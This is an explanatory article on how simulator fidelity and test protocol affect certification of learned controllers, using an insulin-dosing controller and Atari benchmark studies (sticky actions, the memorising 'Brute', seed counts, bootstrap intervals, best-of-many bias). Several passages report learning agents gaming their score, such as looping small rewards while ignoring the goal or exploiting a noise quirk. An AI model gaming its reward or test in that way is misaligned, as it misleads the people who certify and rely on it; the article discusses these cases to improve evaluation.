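# Simulator fidelity and evaluation protocol in certifying learned control policies

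## What a simulator test of a learned controller can show

A control policy, or controller, is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A thermostat follows a simple one. Developers make a learned policy by fitting the rule to data, or by letting a program improve it through trial and error (called reinforcement learning), rather than writing it by hand. They train such policies to move robots, trade securities and dose insulin, usually testing them first in a simulator, a computer model of the robot, market or patient. Somebody then has to decide whether the simulated result is good enough to put the controller into use. Certification here means any formal decision of that kind, from a regulator's clearance of a medical device to a trading firm's own signed attestation.

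A simulator test produces a number that depends on how realistic the simulator is and on many choices about how to run the test.

### An insulin controller as a running example

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much can cause seizures or loss of consciousness within hours, while too little damages blood vessels over years. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka, 2011) describes the usual automated system, in which a sensor measures glucose under the skin, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The controller in the running example reads the sensor and sets a dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

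Learned controllers of this sort have already dosed a small number of people. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026) reports a pilot trial in which time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, was 86.1% with a neural network and 87.5% with an established algorithm. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) summarises another pilot, in which six adults used a neural-network system for a week without telling it about their meals and had a time in range of 67.7%. That network closely copied the doses of an existing algorithm, which is a more cautious design than a policy that finds its own rule by trial and error. Papers on policies learned by trial and error often report only simulations. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement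 Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) covers only virtual adults and gives the danger of insulin dosing as the reason.

*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* divides a diabetes simulator into four parts: a model of the patient's glucose and insulin, a model of the sensor and its errors, the controller, and a model of the pump. The most widely used simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova, and the US regulator accepts it in place of animal trials. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a virtual patient as one set of parameter values in a shared template model, representing one plausible individual. The full Virginia–Padova population has 300 virtual patients, but the software package described in *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*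 includes only 30: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children.

An episode is one complete run of the controller, from a start state to an end. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses episodes of 48 simulated hours, which end early if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL. With a dose every five minutes, a full episode would include 576 doses. After each step the simulator gives a reward, a number that is higher when glucose is where it should be. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The study also subtracts 10,000 when an episode ends early.

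The learning program maximises return, which may differ from what a doctor cares about. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a study of how researchers test game-playing programs, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out that in some Atari games a program can score many points by collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring the goal of the game. In a diabetes paper, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) accordingly train on a hand-built reward but report time in range and other clinical measures.

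The evaluation protocol is the fixed set of rules that specifies which virtual patients take part in the test, what they eat, where their glucose starts, how much randomness the simulator adds (for example through sticky actions, where it sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one), how many episodes to run, when to cut an episode off, and how to summarize the scores. The 2025 forecasting paper simulated each virtual adult for 44 days, used the first 30 to warm up the policy, and scored it on the same adult over the last 14. Kwon and colleagues trained on one virtual patient per group and scored the policy on nine others. A controller could do well under one protocol and badly under the other, and which result matters depends on whether the finished product would get a month to adjust to each wearer.

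### Scoring an algorithm and approving a controller

Many testing habits in reinforcement learning developed around benchmarks, where scores are used to judge which learning algorithm tends to produce better policies. A certification claim, however, is about whether one finished policy is acceptable for a stated use.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an agent from an algorithm by analogy with animal research. An agent is like one rat in the maze, and an algorithm is like the subspecies, which produces many individuals. They trained 1,000 agents with a single algorithm on Mountain Car, a standard test problem, changing only the seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random draws. The average return was about −425. Most agents scored near −450 and a minority near −250, so the average described hardly any of them. The average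 is a sensible benchmark result, but a hospital would receive one agent and would want to know which group it belonged to.

Random seeds serve different purposes in benchmarking and certification. In a benchmark, each seed usually starts a new training run, and researchers use the spread between runs to judge how reliable the algorithm is. For certification, the developer trains once, freezes the controller, and varies only the patients, meals, and sensor noise drawn for the test. A developer who reports an average over ten training seeds has tested ten different controllers, only one of which will be used.

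The best protocol for comparing learning algorithms can be a poor one for certifying a controller. Machado and his co-authors recommended scoring the last episodes of training, with no separate test phase, because this favours algorithms that improve steadily. But the policy is still changing during those episodes, so the score doesn't measure any fixed controller. They criticised the older practice of freezing the policy and then testing it because it hides how much experience the learning took. A certifier can accept that drawback, and the older practice is much closer to what certification needs. Their warning about selection applies in both settings. If researchers pick the best policy seen during training and report the score they used to pick it, that score is biased upwards, and they need a second, independent evaluation.

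Certification also needs a threshold, whereas a benchmark can rely on a ranking alone. *GUIDE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for type 1 diabetes, lists the usual clinical targets: time in range above 70%, time below 70 mg/dL under 4%, and time above 180 mg/dL under 25%. A ranking doesn't show whether an algorithm meets these targets, since the best of eight algorithms may miss one and the worst may meet them all. If a controller keeps learning after approval, a test of the frozen version doesn't cover later versions.

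### Three gaps between the reported number and the real one

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) considers how to estimate a fixed controller's average real-world score when real trials are scarce and simulated ones are easy to run. It defines the simulator's bias as the real average minus the simulated average. If the score is time in range, this single difference is too coarse for deciding what to do about the bias, because it combines causes that need different remedies.

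The split that follows is simple bookkeeping, introduced here to organise the later discussion and not taken from any published result. It uses four averages for the same controller:

- A is the average that the developer reports, from a finite number of simulated runs.
- T is the average that the same simulator would give under the same test conditions if the runs went on for ever.
- D is the simulator's long-run average under the conditions of actual use.
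- R is the real average under the conditions of actual use.

Then

R − A = (T − A) + (D − T) + (R − D)

This holds for any values because T and D cancel. T − A is the sampling error, which comes from stopping after finitely many runs. D − T is the condition gap. Both averages come from the simulator, and only the patients, meals or settings differ. R − D is the model gap, the difference between the world and the simulator under the same conditions.

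In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an insulin controller on 20 episodes with virtual adults who announce every meal. In use, some wearers are adolescents, and people forget to announce meals. Real sensors and bodies also behave in ways the simulator's equations leave out.

| Quantity (invented figures) | Time in range, % | Gap from the line above, points |
|---|---|---|
| A: reported average, 20 runs | 82 | |
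| T: simulator, test conditions, endless runs | 81 | −1 (sampling error) |
| D: simulator, conditions of use, endless runs | 74 | −7 (condition gap) |
| R: real patients, conditions of use | 69 | −5 (model gap) |

The gaps add up to −13 points. The reported figure clears the 70% target comfortably and the real one just misses it.

The developer might respond by running more simulations. If time in range varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 8 points, a 95% confidence interval around the average extends about 3.7 points either way with 20 independent runs, and about 0.35 with 2,000. The reported average settles close to 81. The remaining 12-point gap does not change, because extra runs on announced meals provide no information about forgotten ones, or about physiology that the equations lack. A careless reader could mistake the narrower interval for stronger evidence about patients.

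The condition gap can be measured inside the simulator, and Kwon's team measured something very like it. PPO-Lag, a common reinforcement-learning method with an added penalty for breaking safety limits, averaged 85.3% time in range on the virtual patients it had trained on and 75.2% on unseen ones. Six of the other seven methods also lost between 8 and 13 points. The exception gained 2 points but stayed below 40% on every patient. The other seven all fell below the 80% that the team required in training, but on average stayed above the 70% clinical target, so whether this counts as failure depends on the threshold. Training on a single patient per group is a harsh set-up, and a developer with more varied training patients would probably see a smaller drop. These results don't measure the model gap, because no real patient took part.

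Measuring the model gap requires running the real system. The closest published method is the "rectifier" that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) use for robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They run a small number of real trials, recreate each one in simulation with the same objects and starting positions, and average the real-minus-simulated differences. They then add this average to the result of a much larger batch of simulations. Because each pair shares the same conditions, the difference reflects the simulator rather than a change of task. The method needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials to reach similarly tight bounds, so most of the real testing is still necessary.

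Whether an effect counts toward the condition gap or the model gap depends on what the simulator can represent. Balmus and colleagues note that simulated trials generally leave out missed treatment and dosing errors. In such a simulator, the effect of a patient ignoring advice is part of the model gap. Kwon and colleagues' simulator includes patients who decline recommendations, so a developer can change that setting and count the effect toward the condition gap.

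The gaps can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. If the simulator in the invented example had been too pessimistic by 7 points instead of too optimistic by 5, the real average would have been 81%, almost exactly what the developer reported. The simulator would have been no more accurate, and the agreement would disappear with the next change of patients. The gaps also need to be added up separately for each measure, because a controller could have a small total gap in time in range and a large one in time below 70 mg/dL, where errors are more dangerous.

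### Why developers simulate at all

Speed is the obvious reason to test in a simulator. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, reported that simulating 24 hours of automated control took under 2 seconds. At that rate, a single computer could simulate a full year for all 300 virtual patients in about two and a half days. The same test in people would take 300 patient-years and involve recruitment, expense and dropouts.

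Real trials also have a sampling problem. According to Badithela and colleagues, most robotics studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 physical trials. A robot that succeeds in 24 of 30 trials has a success rate of 80%, give or take about 14 points. Real testing removes the model gap, but an affordable number of trials often leaves a large sampling error, so it makes sense to want evidence from both simulation and real trials.

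A simulator also allows experiments that would be unethical on people. Trial-and-error learning involves trying bad doses, and no ethics board would let a program learn the effect of a tenfold overdose by giving one to a patient. Even for a finished controller, some of the most informative tests are too dangerous to run on patients. Elleri and colleagues list sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, lost communication between the system's parts, unannounced meals and wrongly estimated carbohydrates. These events are so rare that an ordinary trial might never include them, but they can do enough harm that a developer wants to know beforehand how the controller will respond.

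Kovatchev stated that a good result in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people. He valued simulation for testing extreme situations and stability and for ruling out poor designs, and called it a prerequisite for clinical trials but not a substitute. A simulated failure and a simulated pass therefore support different conclusions. If the controller keeps dosing through a sensor dropout and sends virtual patients into severe hypoglycaemia, the developer has a fault to investigate before anyone wears the device, though the fault may be in the simulator. A pass shows only that the controller can handle the kinds of dropout that someone thought to program.

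## How randomness in the simulator changes the score

In a simulator with no randomness, a controller can earn a high score without reacting to anything it observes. A well-studied example is Atari games run in the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 console and lets other programs play its games. Each game starts in the same state, and the same joystick moves always produce the same screens and the same score. A program that finds a high-scoring sequence of moves can therefore store it and replay it for the same score. Engineers call this open-loop control, as opposed to closed-loop control, in which each action depends on what the controller has just observed.

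Atari games varied more when people played them. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that Atari programmers commonly used a number generator that advanced with every frame, including on the title screen. People take an unpredictable time to start playing, so the numbers differed from one game to the next. A program can start on exactly the same frame each time, so this variation is lost even though the simulator copies the console.

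An insulin simulator would have the same weakness if a developer used the same virtual patient and meals in every run and switched off the sensor noise. A fixed list of 576 doses, enough for a 48-hour episode, could keep that patient's glucose in range without using any sensor readings. The list would get the same score as a controller that responds to glucose, but it would be dangerous for a real person who ate lunch an hour late.

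### The Brute, a program that plays from memory

Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute to find out how well memorising works. Some of them had written it specifically to exploit the determinism of the Atari simulator. It stores its experience as a tree, in which each node is a history: the full list of actions and screens since the game began. It works as follows:

1. The Brute starts at the root of the tree, where nothing has happened yet. At each node it takes the action with the highest stored value. Now and then it tries a random action instead, and it does this less often at nodes it has visited many times.
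2. When an action leads somewhere new, the Brute adds a node and records the reward. Beyond the edge of the tree it has no values to go on, so it plays at random until the game ends.
3. It then works backwards along the path it has just played. The value of each action becomes the reward that followed it plus the value of the best known action at the next node. Untried actions count as minus infinity.
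4. It restarts the game and follows the best path in the updated tree.

Suppose the best path so far scores 500 points, 300 of them from the tenth action onward. In a later game, the Brute happens to try a different tenth action and collects 350 points from there on. The new path is worth 550 points, so the Brute switches to it. Because the game is deterministic, one visit gives a path's exact value, and replaying this path always scores 550. The tree includes the screens, but they add no information because the actions determine them.

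This crude method scored surprisingly well. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier test, under a different protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The scores alone would have made it look like the better player.

### Sticky actions and the delay they cause

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as the standard remedy. At each frame, the simulator executes either the action that the program has just chosen or the action that it executed on the frame before:

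- with probability 1 − ς, the newly chosen action
- with probability ς, the previously executed action

The recommended value for the stickiness, ς, is 0.25. If a program holds the joystick in one position, the rule changes nothing. If it switches from left to right, the switch has a 25% chance of not happening on that frame.

The length of the delay follows from the rule. For a new action to arrive exactly k frames late, the simulator has to repeat the old action k times in a row, with probability ς each time, and then let the new one through, with probability 1 − ς. So

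P(delay of k frames) = ς^k (1 − ς)

The 2017 paper mistakenly swaps the two factors, printing (1 − ς)^k ς. At a stickiness of 0.25, a new action would take effect immediately only 25% of the time under that formula, which contradicts the paper's rule. Under the correct formula, a new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, after one frame about 19% of the time and after two frames about 5%.

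The mean delay m can be calculated from what happens on the first frame. With probability 1 − ς there is no delay. With probability ς the program loses one frame, and the mean remaining delay is again m. Therefore m = ς(1 + m), which gives m = ς / (1 − ς), or one third of a frame at a stickiness of 0.25. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so the average delay is under 6 milliseconds.

Most programs use frame skipping, holding each chosen action for four or five frames. The simulator applies the sticky rule on each of those frames until the new action takes effect. A four-frame decision has no effect only if the simulator repeats the old action on all four frames, which has a probability of 0.25^4, or about 0.4%. For the five-frame decisions that Machado and colleagues used, the probability is about 0.1%.

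These delays are small, but they add up for a program that relies on an exact sequence. If each decision changes the action, the chance that ten changes in a row all happen on time is 0.75^10, or about 6%, and for twenty changes it is about 0.3%. A late move often alters something on the screen, which puts the Brute at a node it has never visited and has no stored values for. A program that responds to the screen can continue from there.

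### What happened to the scores

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning algorithms, Deep Q-Networks (DQN) and Sarsa. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. Sarsa estimates these values with a simpler linear formula, using features that describe the relative positions of coloured blobs. All three played five games for 50 million frames, first without randomness and then with a stickiness of 0.25. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, and then over several training runs.

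| Game | Brute, without → with sticky actions | Sarsa, without → with | DQN, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, the two games where it had been ahead. It had trained with sticky actions for the full 50 million frames, and its code could store the frequencies of different outcomes, but it failed because the same long history rarely occurred twice. In the other three games, it scored the lowest of the three methods even without randomness, so memorising isn't a good strategy in every deterministic game.

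The authors concluded that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is fair for DQN, whose scores barely changed in four of the five games, though it lost 11% on Asterix. It is harder to accept for Sarsa, which scored lower in every game and fell by 19%, or 140 points, on Space Invaders. With 24 training runs on each side and the reported spread between runs, the standard error of that difference is about 19 points, so the fall is very unlikely to be chance. Sarsa may have been exploiting the determinism a little, or exact timing may matter in Space Invaders even to an agent that responds to the screen. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, sticky actions missed one of the authors' design goals, which was to keep the game equally difficult for algorithms that don't rely on determinism.

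The ranking of the algorithms on Space Invaders also reversed. Without randomness, the Brute came first, Sarsa second and DQN third. With sticky actions, DQN came first, Sarsa second and the Brute last. This one setting would therefore change which algorithm someone chose, even if they were only comparing Sarsa and DQN.

Rankings were more stable in later tests. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, compared DQN with Rainbow, a successor that adds several improvements to it. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with sticky actions, which usually lowered the scores, although they seemed to raise Rainbow's score on Space Invaders. This comparison covers only one pair of related programs in a handful of games, so it doesn't rule out reversals between programs with closer scores, such as Sarsa and DQN.

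Castro and colleagues also show that a change in ranking can be hard to trace to its cause. On Seaquest, a DQN descendant called C51 led by a wide margin when each program used its originally published settings. Under a common set of defaults that included sticky actions, another descendant, IQN, took the lead. But the defaults also changed the rule for ending an episode and how often the programs acted at random, so we can't tell from this comparison how much sticky actions contributed.

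Some of the loss under sticky actions may have nothing to do with control. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that still beat the human benchmark when trained and tested with sticky actions, but scored lower than the version without them. Part of the agent learned from records of which action it had taken, and some of these records were wrong because the simulator had executed a different action. The developers suspected that these errors explained much of the gap. Hausknecht and Stone had noted in 2015 that a simulator that overrides an action can either report this to the agent or hide it. Reporting it complicates the interface, while hiding it withholds information that the agent might need.

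### Other ways to add randomness

Hausknecht and Stone tested three kinds of noise on frozen policies, as a certifier would. The policies were two sets of neural networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm. The memorizing-NEAT set had evolved on deterministic games and tended to memorise sequences. The randomized-NEAT set had evolved with a 0.5% chance of a random action on each frame, and it scored lower in a deterministic game but tolerated noise better. Hausknecht and Stone argued that a good test should lower the memorising networks' scores without lowering those of the other set.

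Their first method made the program do nothing for a random period of up to 499 frames, or about eight seconds, at the start of each game. This changed the memorisers' scores in every game except Pitfall, where they scored zero anyway, but it also lowered the randomized networks' scores considerably. Their second method replaced chosen actions with random ones, and even a 0.5% replacement rate sharply reduced the memorisers' scores. Repeating the previous action at random, which is essentially the sticky-action rule, reduced the memorisers' scores just as much and had very little effect on the randomized networks' scores.

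That result is the best direct support for sticky actions, but the comparison is slightly uneven. The randomized networks were trained with one kind of action noise, so they weren't a neutral example of networks that respond to the screen. Hausknecht and Stone also acknowledge that any randomness imposed from outside the game will lower a learning program's score somewhat.

Machado and colleagues reviewed a wider set of methods. The table combines their points with what follows from how each method works.

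| Method | What the simulator does | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial no-ops | Makes the program do nothing for a random number of frames at the start | A single sequence replayed from the first frame | A separate memorised sequence for each start; has no effect in Freeway |
| Human starts | Begins at a random point taken from a person's game | Poor play in unfamiliar situations | A separate memorised sequence for each start |
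| Uniform action noise | Sometimes substitutes a random legal action | Memorised sequences at any point in the game | The difference between memorising and careful play that one wrong move can ruin |
| Random frame skips | Makes each action last a random number of frames | Memorised timing | Delayed responses, since each new action takes effect at once |
| Asynchronous timing | Lets communication delays vary as they do in a live system | Memorised timing, if the delays vary enough | Memorising on fast connections, where the delays vanish; nobody can repeat the test exactly |
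| Sticky actions | Sometimes repeats the previous action | Memorised sequences at any point in the game | Random events, faulty observations and long interruptions |

No-ops and human starts randomise only the first state, and everything after it is still deterministic. *First return, then explore* (2020), which presents a game-playing program called Go-Explore, points out that the usual no-op protocol has only 30 possible starting states. A program like the Brute can recognise which one it is in and keep a separate tree for each. Human starts are more varied, but someone has to select them, and scores from different starts aren't comparable. For example, a full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, but a program that starts halfway through may be unable to reach that total.

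Uniform action noise has the opposite fault, because it can penalize good play. In the game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life after one wrong jump at the edge, so a random action there can lose a life even when the program was playing carefully. A fixed random delay also causes trouble in Q*bert, because the old action continues until the delay is over even if the program has chosen a new one. With sticky actions, the program can send a "do nothing" command before it reaches the edge, and the command will very probably take effect in time.

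*First return, then explore* defends sticky actions as realistic as well as convenient. People press buttons slightly early or late, or hold them too long, and Atari's designers made the games for such players. A program should therefore be able to match human scores despite the noise. The paper still tests Go-Explore with sticky actions and no-ops together, in case no-ops pose some difficulty that sticky actions don't.

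### Kinds of uncertainty that sticky actions leave out

All the sticky rule can do is delay or drop a command. A controller may cope well with that and fail when the sensor is wrong or when the system it controls changes. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, divide the uncertainty a controller can face into five kinds:

- Action-dependent noise: the system executes something other than the chosen action. Sticky actions belong here. For an insulin controller, an example is a pump that misses a command.
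- Random events that don't depend on the action, such as an unplanned meal.
- Concept drift, where the rules of the system change over time. A wearer's response to insulin might shift during an illness.
- Observations that contain the necessary information in a form the controller has to learn to interpret. Ordinary Atari screens are the paper's example.
- Missing information, where no amount of interpretation can recover the relevant fact from the current observation. A glucose reading doesn't reveal that its wearer has just started eating.

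To test these, the researchers modified four Atari games and trained two programs, DreamerV3 and STORM, on each version. Both programs learn a world model, an internal model that predicts what the game will do next. In Boxing, the scores looked like this:

| Version of Boxing | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 84 | 86 |
| Random action substituted 30% of the time | 39 | 29 |
| Players' colours swapped at random moments | 43 | 55 |
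| Opponent hidden 70% of the time | 57 | 53 |
| Opponent hidden 70% of the time, but only after step 300 | 42 | 22 |
| Score and clock hidden throughout | 87 | 85 |

Hiding the score and clock made almost no difference, presumably because neither program needed them. Hiding the opponent partway through the episode hurt performance more than hiding it from the start, even though the opponent was visible for the first 300 steps. This suggests that the change itself did harm, apart from the missing information. Each figure averages only three training runs, and some of the spreads are very wide, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

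Another game, BankHeist, shows more clearly the risk of testing with only one kind of noise. In the ordinary game, STORM scored 1,016 and DreamerV3 562. With random action substitution, STORM scored 128 and DreamerV3 198. With the city blocks hidden in 75% of frames, STORM scored 43 and DreamerV3 850. A developer who tested only with action noise would have had no reason to expect STORM's score to collapse when the blocks were hidden.

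DreamerV3 got its high score by mostly avoiding the hidden area rather than coping with the missing blocks. It stayed near the city gates, moved from city to city and robbed whatever banks were close by. In Gopher, a modification that sometimes cancelled a reward more than tripled DreamerV3's average score, from 3,235 to 11,334, though scores varied enormously between runs. The researchers attribute this to a quirk in their implementation of the noise. Adding randomness to a simulator can thus create a new loophole while closing an old one, so developers should look at what the controller does as well as its score.

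The programs' predictions were also badly overconfident. In BankHeist, the researchers repeated a single action for 1,000 steps, with and without random teleports between cities. The teleports raised the variance of the game's outcomes by about 300, but the programs' predicted variance rose by less than 0.02. A controller that plans with one of these programs would treat an uncertain outcome as nearly certain.

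These experiments support testing several kinds of uncertainty, but they don't measure sticky actions directly. Barsainyan and colleagues call their action noise sticky, but their code substitutes a random action instead of repeating the last one, and Hausknecht and Stone found random actions to be the harsher disturbance. There is also no common scale for comparing a 30% chance of a random action with hiding an opponent 70% of the time, so the scores can't show which kind of uncertainty is worst in general.

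### Choosing noise for a real controller

The Atari defaults make little sense for an insulin pump. A stickiness of 0.25 would interfere with about 72 of the controller's 288 daily decisions. If the controller gave a large dose for a meal and then chose zero, the simulator would repeat the large dose a quarter of the time. Holding the joystick for one extra frame does little harm in most Atari games, but insulin accumulates in the body, so a repeated dose could cause severe hypoglycaemia. A controller might therefore fail the test because of a simulated fault that its pump doesn't have.

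The same test would almost never produce an hour without communication, a fault that the pump might well have. The pump would have to miss twelve commands in a row. If each command independently has a 25% chance of failing, the probability of that happening from any given moment is about one in 17 million. Real interruptions tend to come in blocks, because a flat battery or a blocked tube stays that way until somebody fixes it. The developer needs to simulate how long interruptions last as well as how often they begin. The simulator also has to copy what the pump does when it receives no command, which might be to stop or to continue at a preset rate.

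Sensor error needs similar care, because a simulator that includes only independent errors will make the controller look safer than it is. Suppose each glucose reading is off by about 10 mg/dL, independently of the others. Averaged over an hour of twelve readings, the error shrinks to about 3 mg/dL. A badly calibrated sensor that always reads 10 mg/dL too high has errors of the same typical size, but its average will still be 10 mg/dL too high after an hour, and the controller will keep giving slightly too much insulin.

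The developer can measure delays between command and delivery on the actual device and draw simulated delays from those measurements, including the rare long ones. The simulator should give the controller the same information about delays that it will have in use. For example, the simulated pump should report how much insulin it delivered if the real pump does, and not otherwise. If only the simulated pump reports the dose, a controller that needs this information to perform well is tested under easier conditions than it will face in use.

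Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark that Barsainyan and colleagues describe, covers sixty robotics and control tasks and sorts disturbances by whether they affect what the controller observes, what it commands, or the environment itself. This is a useful checklist for the insulin controller, where the three categories correspond to the sensor, the pump and the wearer. A developer who has added noise to only one of them has not tested the other two.

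Adding noise changes the simulator's long-run average under test conditions. It narrows the gap between the test and actual use only if the noise resembles what happens in use. Since no set of measurements will be perfect, it helps to report the score with no noise, with the measured amount, and with more than that. A steep fall at very low noise suggests that the controller has memorised a sequence. If time in range falls only from 78% at the measured pump delay to 76% at twice that delay, the controller has some margin, but if it falls to 55%, the result depends on the delay staying close to its measured value.

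## How runs are counted and summarised

Suppose a developer trains an insulin controller eight times, with a different seed each time, and measures the time in range of each finished policy. The eight scores (invented for this example) are 20, 70, 71, 78, 82, 83, 84 and 86%. The developer could truthfully report any of these figures:

| Summary | Result, % | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 86 | Keep only the highest score |
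| Median | 80 | Take the midpoint of the fourth and fifth scores |
| Interquartile mean | 78.5 | Drop the lowest two and highest two, then average the rest |
| Mean | 71.8 | Average all eight |

The headline figure varies by 14 points depending on how the same runs are summarised. All four figures meet the 70% clinical target, although one policy scored only 20%. If that policy had scored 60%, the mean would rise to 76.8% and the other three figures would not change.

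Ignoring extreme scores makes more sense when a benchmark covers many different games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean for that purpose in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Researchers usually rescale Atari scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. On the game James Bond, two programs scored above 50 on this scale, which is enough to distort a mean over 55 games. The median is too insensitive, since a program could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median.

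For a single task, the interquartile mean may drop the runs that matter most. Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN, the neural-network method from the Atari tests, in almost every environment they tried. In Cliff World, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time. The interquartile mean would exclude these agents.

The developer also has to choose which version of each policy to score. Training programs save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and a paper might report the best checkpoint, the last one, or an average over the last 100 training episodes. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), for example, the return of a typical DQN agent had a standard deviation of between 5 and 21 points over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints, depending on the variant and the task. For the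 paper's own method it was at most 0.6. A DQN score from the last checkpoint therefore depends heavily on when training stopped. Averaging the last 100 episodes smooths out these swings, but the result doesn't describe any fixed controller.

The rule for ending an episode also affects the summary. On Mountain Car, Patterson and colleagues found that one algorithm had a much better average, and much less variation between runs, with a 200-step limit than with a 10,000-step limit. The shorter limit caps the points an agent can lose when it gets stuck.

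### How many training runs are enough

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that papers commonly used 3 to 10 training runs per task, mainly because training took so much computing time. Five runs on each of 50 Atari games took more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. To test how reliable so few runs are, they trained several well-known programs 100 times on each of 26 games, then drew small random subsets to imitate papers with fewer runs. The median score varied so much between subsets that a paper could easily have ranked the worse program first. The median needed about 50 to 100 runs to become stable, while the interquartile mean needed far fewer.

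They advised researchers to report an interval instead of a single number and to calculate it with the bootstrap. Given ten scores, the bootstrap draws ten from that list at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. The method assumes very little about how the scores are distributed, but it can only draw from the observed scores. On a task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs went very badly. The probability that ten runs include none of these is 0.95^10, or about 60%. When that happens, the bootstrap has no bad runs to draw, so the interval is too high and too narrow.

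Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested bootstrap confidence intervals by running eight algorithms on fourteen simple environments, about 334,000 times for each combination, so that they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then imitated smaller experiments, 1,000 times at each of several sizes, and counted how often the 95% intervals missed the true average. The intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on how they weighted the environments and baseline algorithms. Where ten seeds were enough, the intervals were too wide to tell the algorithms apart. They advised against trusting the bootstrap with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, and noted that many highly cited papers had used one, three or five.

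This seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found that bootstrap intervals worked well with as few as ten runs per game. But they pooled 26 games and checked one algorithm at a time. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, and they used the mean, which includes the worst runs. A hundred seeds is therefore not a universal minimum. The result for pooled games is little help to the developer of an insulin controller, though, because insulin dosing is a single task. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals for many single games fell short of 95% reliability even with 30 runs.

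Papers from 2026 suggest that reporting intervals has become common faster than running larger experiments. *CIG* (2026), which proposes an exploration method, uses five seeds with an interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals, and describes this approach as "community accepted". *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows that five seeds can still leave wide intervals. Averaged over its tasks, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean score either way with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The benchmark's main results use ten seeds, but the interval on the hardest tasks still extends about 30% either way.

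A developer can also start from the improvement they hope to detect. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, the usual formula for the number of seeds per method is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

where Δ is the true difference. The two constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points. It calculates that a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. Halving the difference quadruples the work.

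Robotics studies, which run 20 to 40 physical trials, have similar problems, and some don't report how many trials they ran. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found a trial count for only 70. More may have reported one, because he counted any figure he couldn't find as missing. *Physical AI* (2026) cites an audit of LIBERO, a popular robotics benchmark, in which many claimed improvements were not statistically significant. It adds that an inconclusive comparison doesn't show that two policies are equally good.

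### Why the best of many looks better than it is

More runs don't help if the developer reports only the best result. The paper on CURL, one of the Atari programs that Agarwal and colleagues examined, reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal's team scored an older program, DER, in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL. The paper on another program, SUNRISE, used the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal's team applied the same selection to DER with a dummy setting that had no effect, and found that this selection explained much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage.

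Suppose a developer has 100 candidate controllers, all with a true time in range of 75%, and the test adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each one's score. The winner is the candidate whose score is raised most by error.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that one error is less than z standard deviations above zero. The probability that all 100 errors are below that level is Φ(z)^100. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, and the average of the largest error is

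∫ z · 100 φ(z) Φ(z)^99 dz ≈ 2.51

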